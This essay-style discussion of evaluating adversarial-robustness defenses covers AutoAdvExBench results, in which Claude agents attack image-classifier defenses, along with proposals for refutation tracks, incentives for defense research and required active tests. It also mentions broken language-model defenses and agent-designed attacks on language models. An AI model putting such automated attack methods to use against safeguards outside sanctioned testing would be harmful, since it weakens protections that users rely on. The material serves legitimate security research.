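
A program can score the result without human judgment because the correct labels are known. It measures the distance between each altered image and its original, runs the defense, and counts the wrong answers. The score doesn't depend on how the agent made the images or whether its explanation is correct. A jailbreak benchmark, by contrast, needs a judge to decide whether each answer is harmful.

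To find defenses, Carlini and colleagues started from almost all the papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in ten years and narrowed them down to 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code. Most of this code didn't run after a few hours of work. They ended up with 51 working implementations of defenses from 46 papers, and added 24 exercises from a self-study course, where the code is short and easy to read. A defense counts as broken if the attack reduces its accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy:

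| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are from the paper's first version, published in March 2025, and the others are from the July 2025 version.

The agents worked in stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to accept an image and return an answer in the required form. It obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and completed a multi-step attack on 11. Many failures had little to do with the theory of attacks. For example, no model in the first version broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old edition of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. The agents also didn't find a way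 around gradients that existed but pointed in a useless direction.

The 37% score is for agents from mid-2025, and no scores for newer models seem to be public. Current agents could probably score far higher. In 2026, an AI agent designed attacks on language models that were stronger than the published ones.

The benchmark's percentages are not failure rates for the papers, because the threshold for a break is half the defense's clean accuracy, regardless of the robust accuracy the paper claimed. If a paper correctly reports 85% clean and 42% robust accuracy, an attack that only confirms the 42% counts as a break, since half of 85% is 42.5%. A defense with the same clean accuracy that claims 70% robust accuracy and falls to 45% would survive. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have simplified some defenses or used poor settings, and that published attacks on some of the defenses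 may have been in the models' training data. But giving a model the relevant attack paper didn't help it much, so memorization probably contributed little.

Cost may matter most to a conference. In the first version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. A reviewer can't spend weeks attacking every submission, but an agent could attack each one before the decision. The conference could easily confirm a successful attack. But a failed attack would be weak evidence that the defense works unless the conference knew how good the agent was at attacking that kind of defense. It could find out by giving the agent a copy of the defense with a planted adversarial example.

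### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the large conferences lack a proper place for researchers to report that they have broken a published defense. Unlike journals, these conferences generally can't retract a paper or attach a correction to it against the wishes of the people who wrote it. Critics can post comments or preprints, but these carry less authority than the accepted paper.

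One of their examples is *Privacy for Free*, an ICML Outstanding Paper in 2022, which claimed that a technique called dataset condensation could be used to train models that were both accurate and private. Carlini and two co-authors replied in a preprint that the technique gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, that a standard method did better, and that one of the proof's assumptions was stronger than its conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention InstaHide, a privacy method whose developers never defined what they meant by "private". Carlini complained that nobody could refute the claim that it was private, since an attack has to show that a definition is violated. Rerunning the code wouldn't reveal a problem of this kind, which is one reason Schaeffer's group wants a track for refutations as well as reproductions.

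They propose that reviewers judge a critique on whether it is correct, addresses a central claim, improves understanding and concerns influential work. Those criticized would be able to respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

Good refutations in machine-learning security mostly do get published. For example, the study of obfuscated gradients appeared at ICML and became one of the field's standard references. But the AutoAdvExBench paper notes that researchers typically don't regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break many at once. Someone who refutes only one paper, as Carlini did with SABRE, has fewer options for publishing the result.

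A special track could also attract petty or hostile submissions, which the proposed criteria are meant to prevent. Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", which had a bug. Such errors can harm researchers whose work was sound, so it makes sense to involve the original researchers in reviewing a refutation.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes, and several of their examples are disputes that members of the team took part in. They show that flawed papers have won prizes and that critics have struggled to be heard, but they can't show how often this happens or that a new track would change it.

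No major machine-learning conference seems to have created a track specifically for refutations. The closest is an experimental reproducibility track at NeurIPS in December 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced it as the first official home at a major conference for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018. It also said that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the journal TMLR must accept a study first, and the papers appear in TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. The track accepts studies of whether a result generalizes, which could include a stronger attack on a published defense. But the original paper must date from 2025 or later, so a new refutation of SABRE would not qualify.

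### The burden on defense papers

Better checks will mostly make work harder for people who develop defenses. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the standards are already uneven. An attack paper needs only one success, perhaps against a single version of a model under favorable conditions, while a defense has to work against every attacker in its threat model. Reviewers also expect a defense to work on different models and datasets without making the models slow or inaccurate. A later attack can overturn the result even after the paper is accepted. A researcher who wants a secure career may therefore prefer to write attack papers.

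Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 systematic reviews and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 at security conferences and journals and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more papers on defenses than on attacks.

These counts are weak evidence of discouragement. They depend on which reviews Zhang chose, and the reviews with the most lopsided ratios were about particular kinds of attack. Zhang points out that companies often keep their defenses secret, so the published literature may understate defense work. Zhang also considers the objection that a young field might need attack papers while it is still learning about the threats. Most of the failed image defenses came from the AI conferences where defense papers are at least as common as attack papers, so high standards evidently did not stop people from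 submitting defenses.

Developers face a heavy burden of proof partly because a single successful attack disproves the claim that a defense stops all attacks, however generous the reviewers are. Developers can reduce that burden by claiming less. Some of the language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke still made attackers try many more times, and a paper could have claimed and measured that increase.

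### Would required active tests help defenders?

No conference appears to require active tests, so how a requirement would affect defense work is a matter of judgment. It would certainly add work at first, because the binarization test needs a lot of computing time and unusual designs need their own version. Nobody has measured how often the test fails sound evaluations, but if it fails many, requiring it would keep good defenses from being published.

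But a required test could also make the burden on developers more predictable. A developer never knows when testing is finished, because a reviewer can always ask for another attack. A required test would set a definite task with a pass mark. Passing wouldn't prove that the defense is robust, but a reviewer who still had doubts would need to explain why an attack that finds planted adversarial examples would miss the real ones. The test would also give developers a chance to find errors, such as the batch-normalization mistake in the evaluation of Sarkar's defense, before someone else publishes them.

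Conferences could share the burden more fairly by asking for controls in attack papers too. For membership inference, the control would be a blind guesser, which takes almost no effort to run and would have raised doubts about the WikiMIA results before publication.

Artifact committees could run some of these tests, since they already have the code working, but the roughly 190 hours of computing per defense in the 2022 study would be a lot to ask of volunteers. It would be more practical for developers to run the test and the committee to repeat it on a small sample of images. Until someone measures the false-alarm rate, a failed test should probably prompt questions from reviewers, not automatic rejection.
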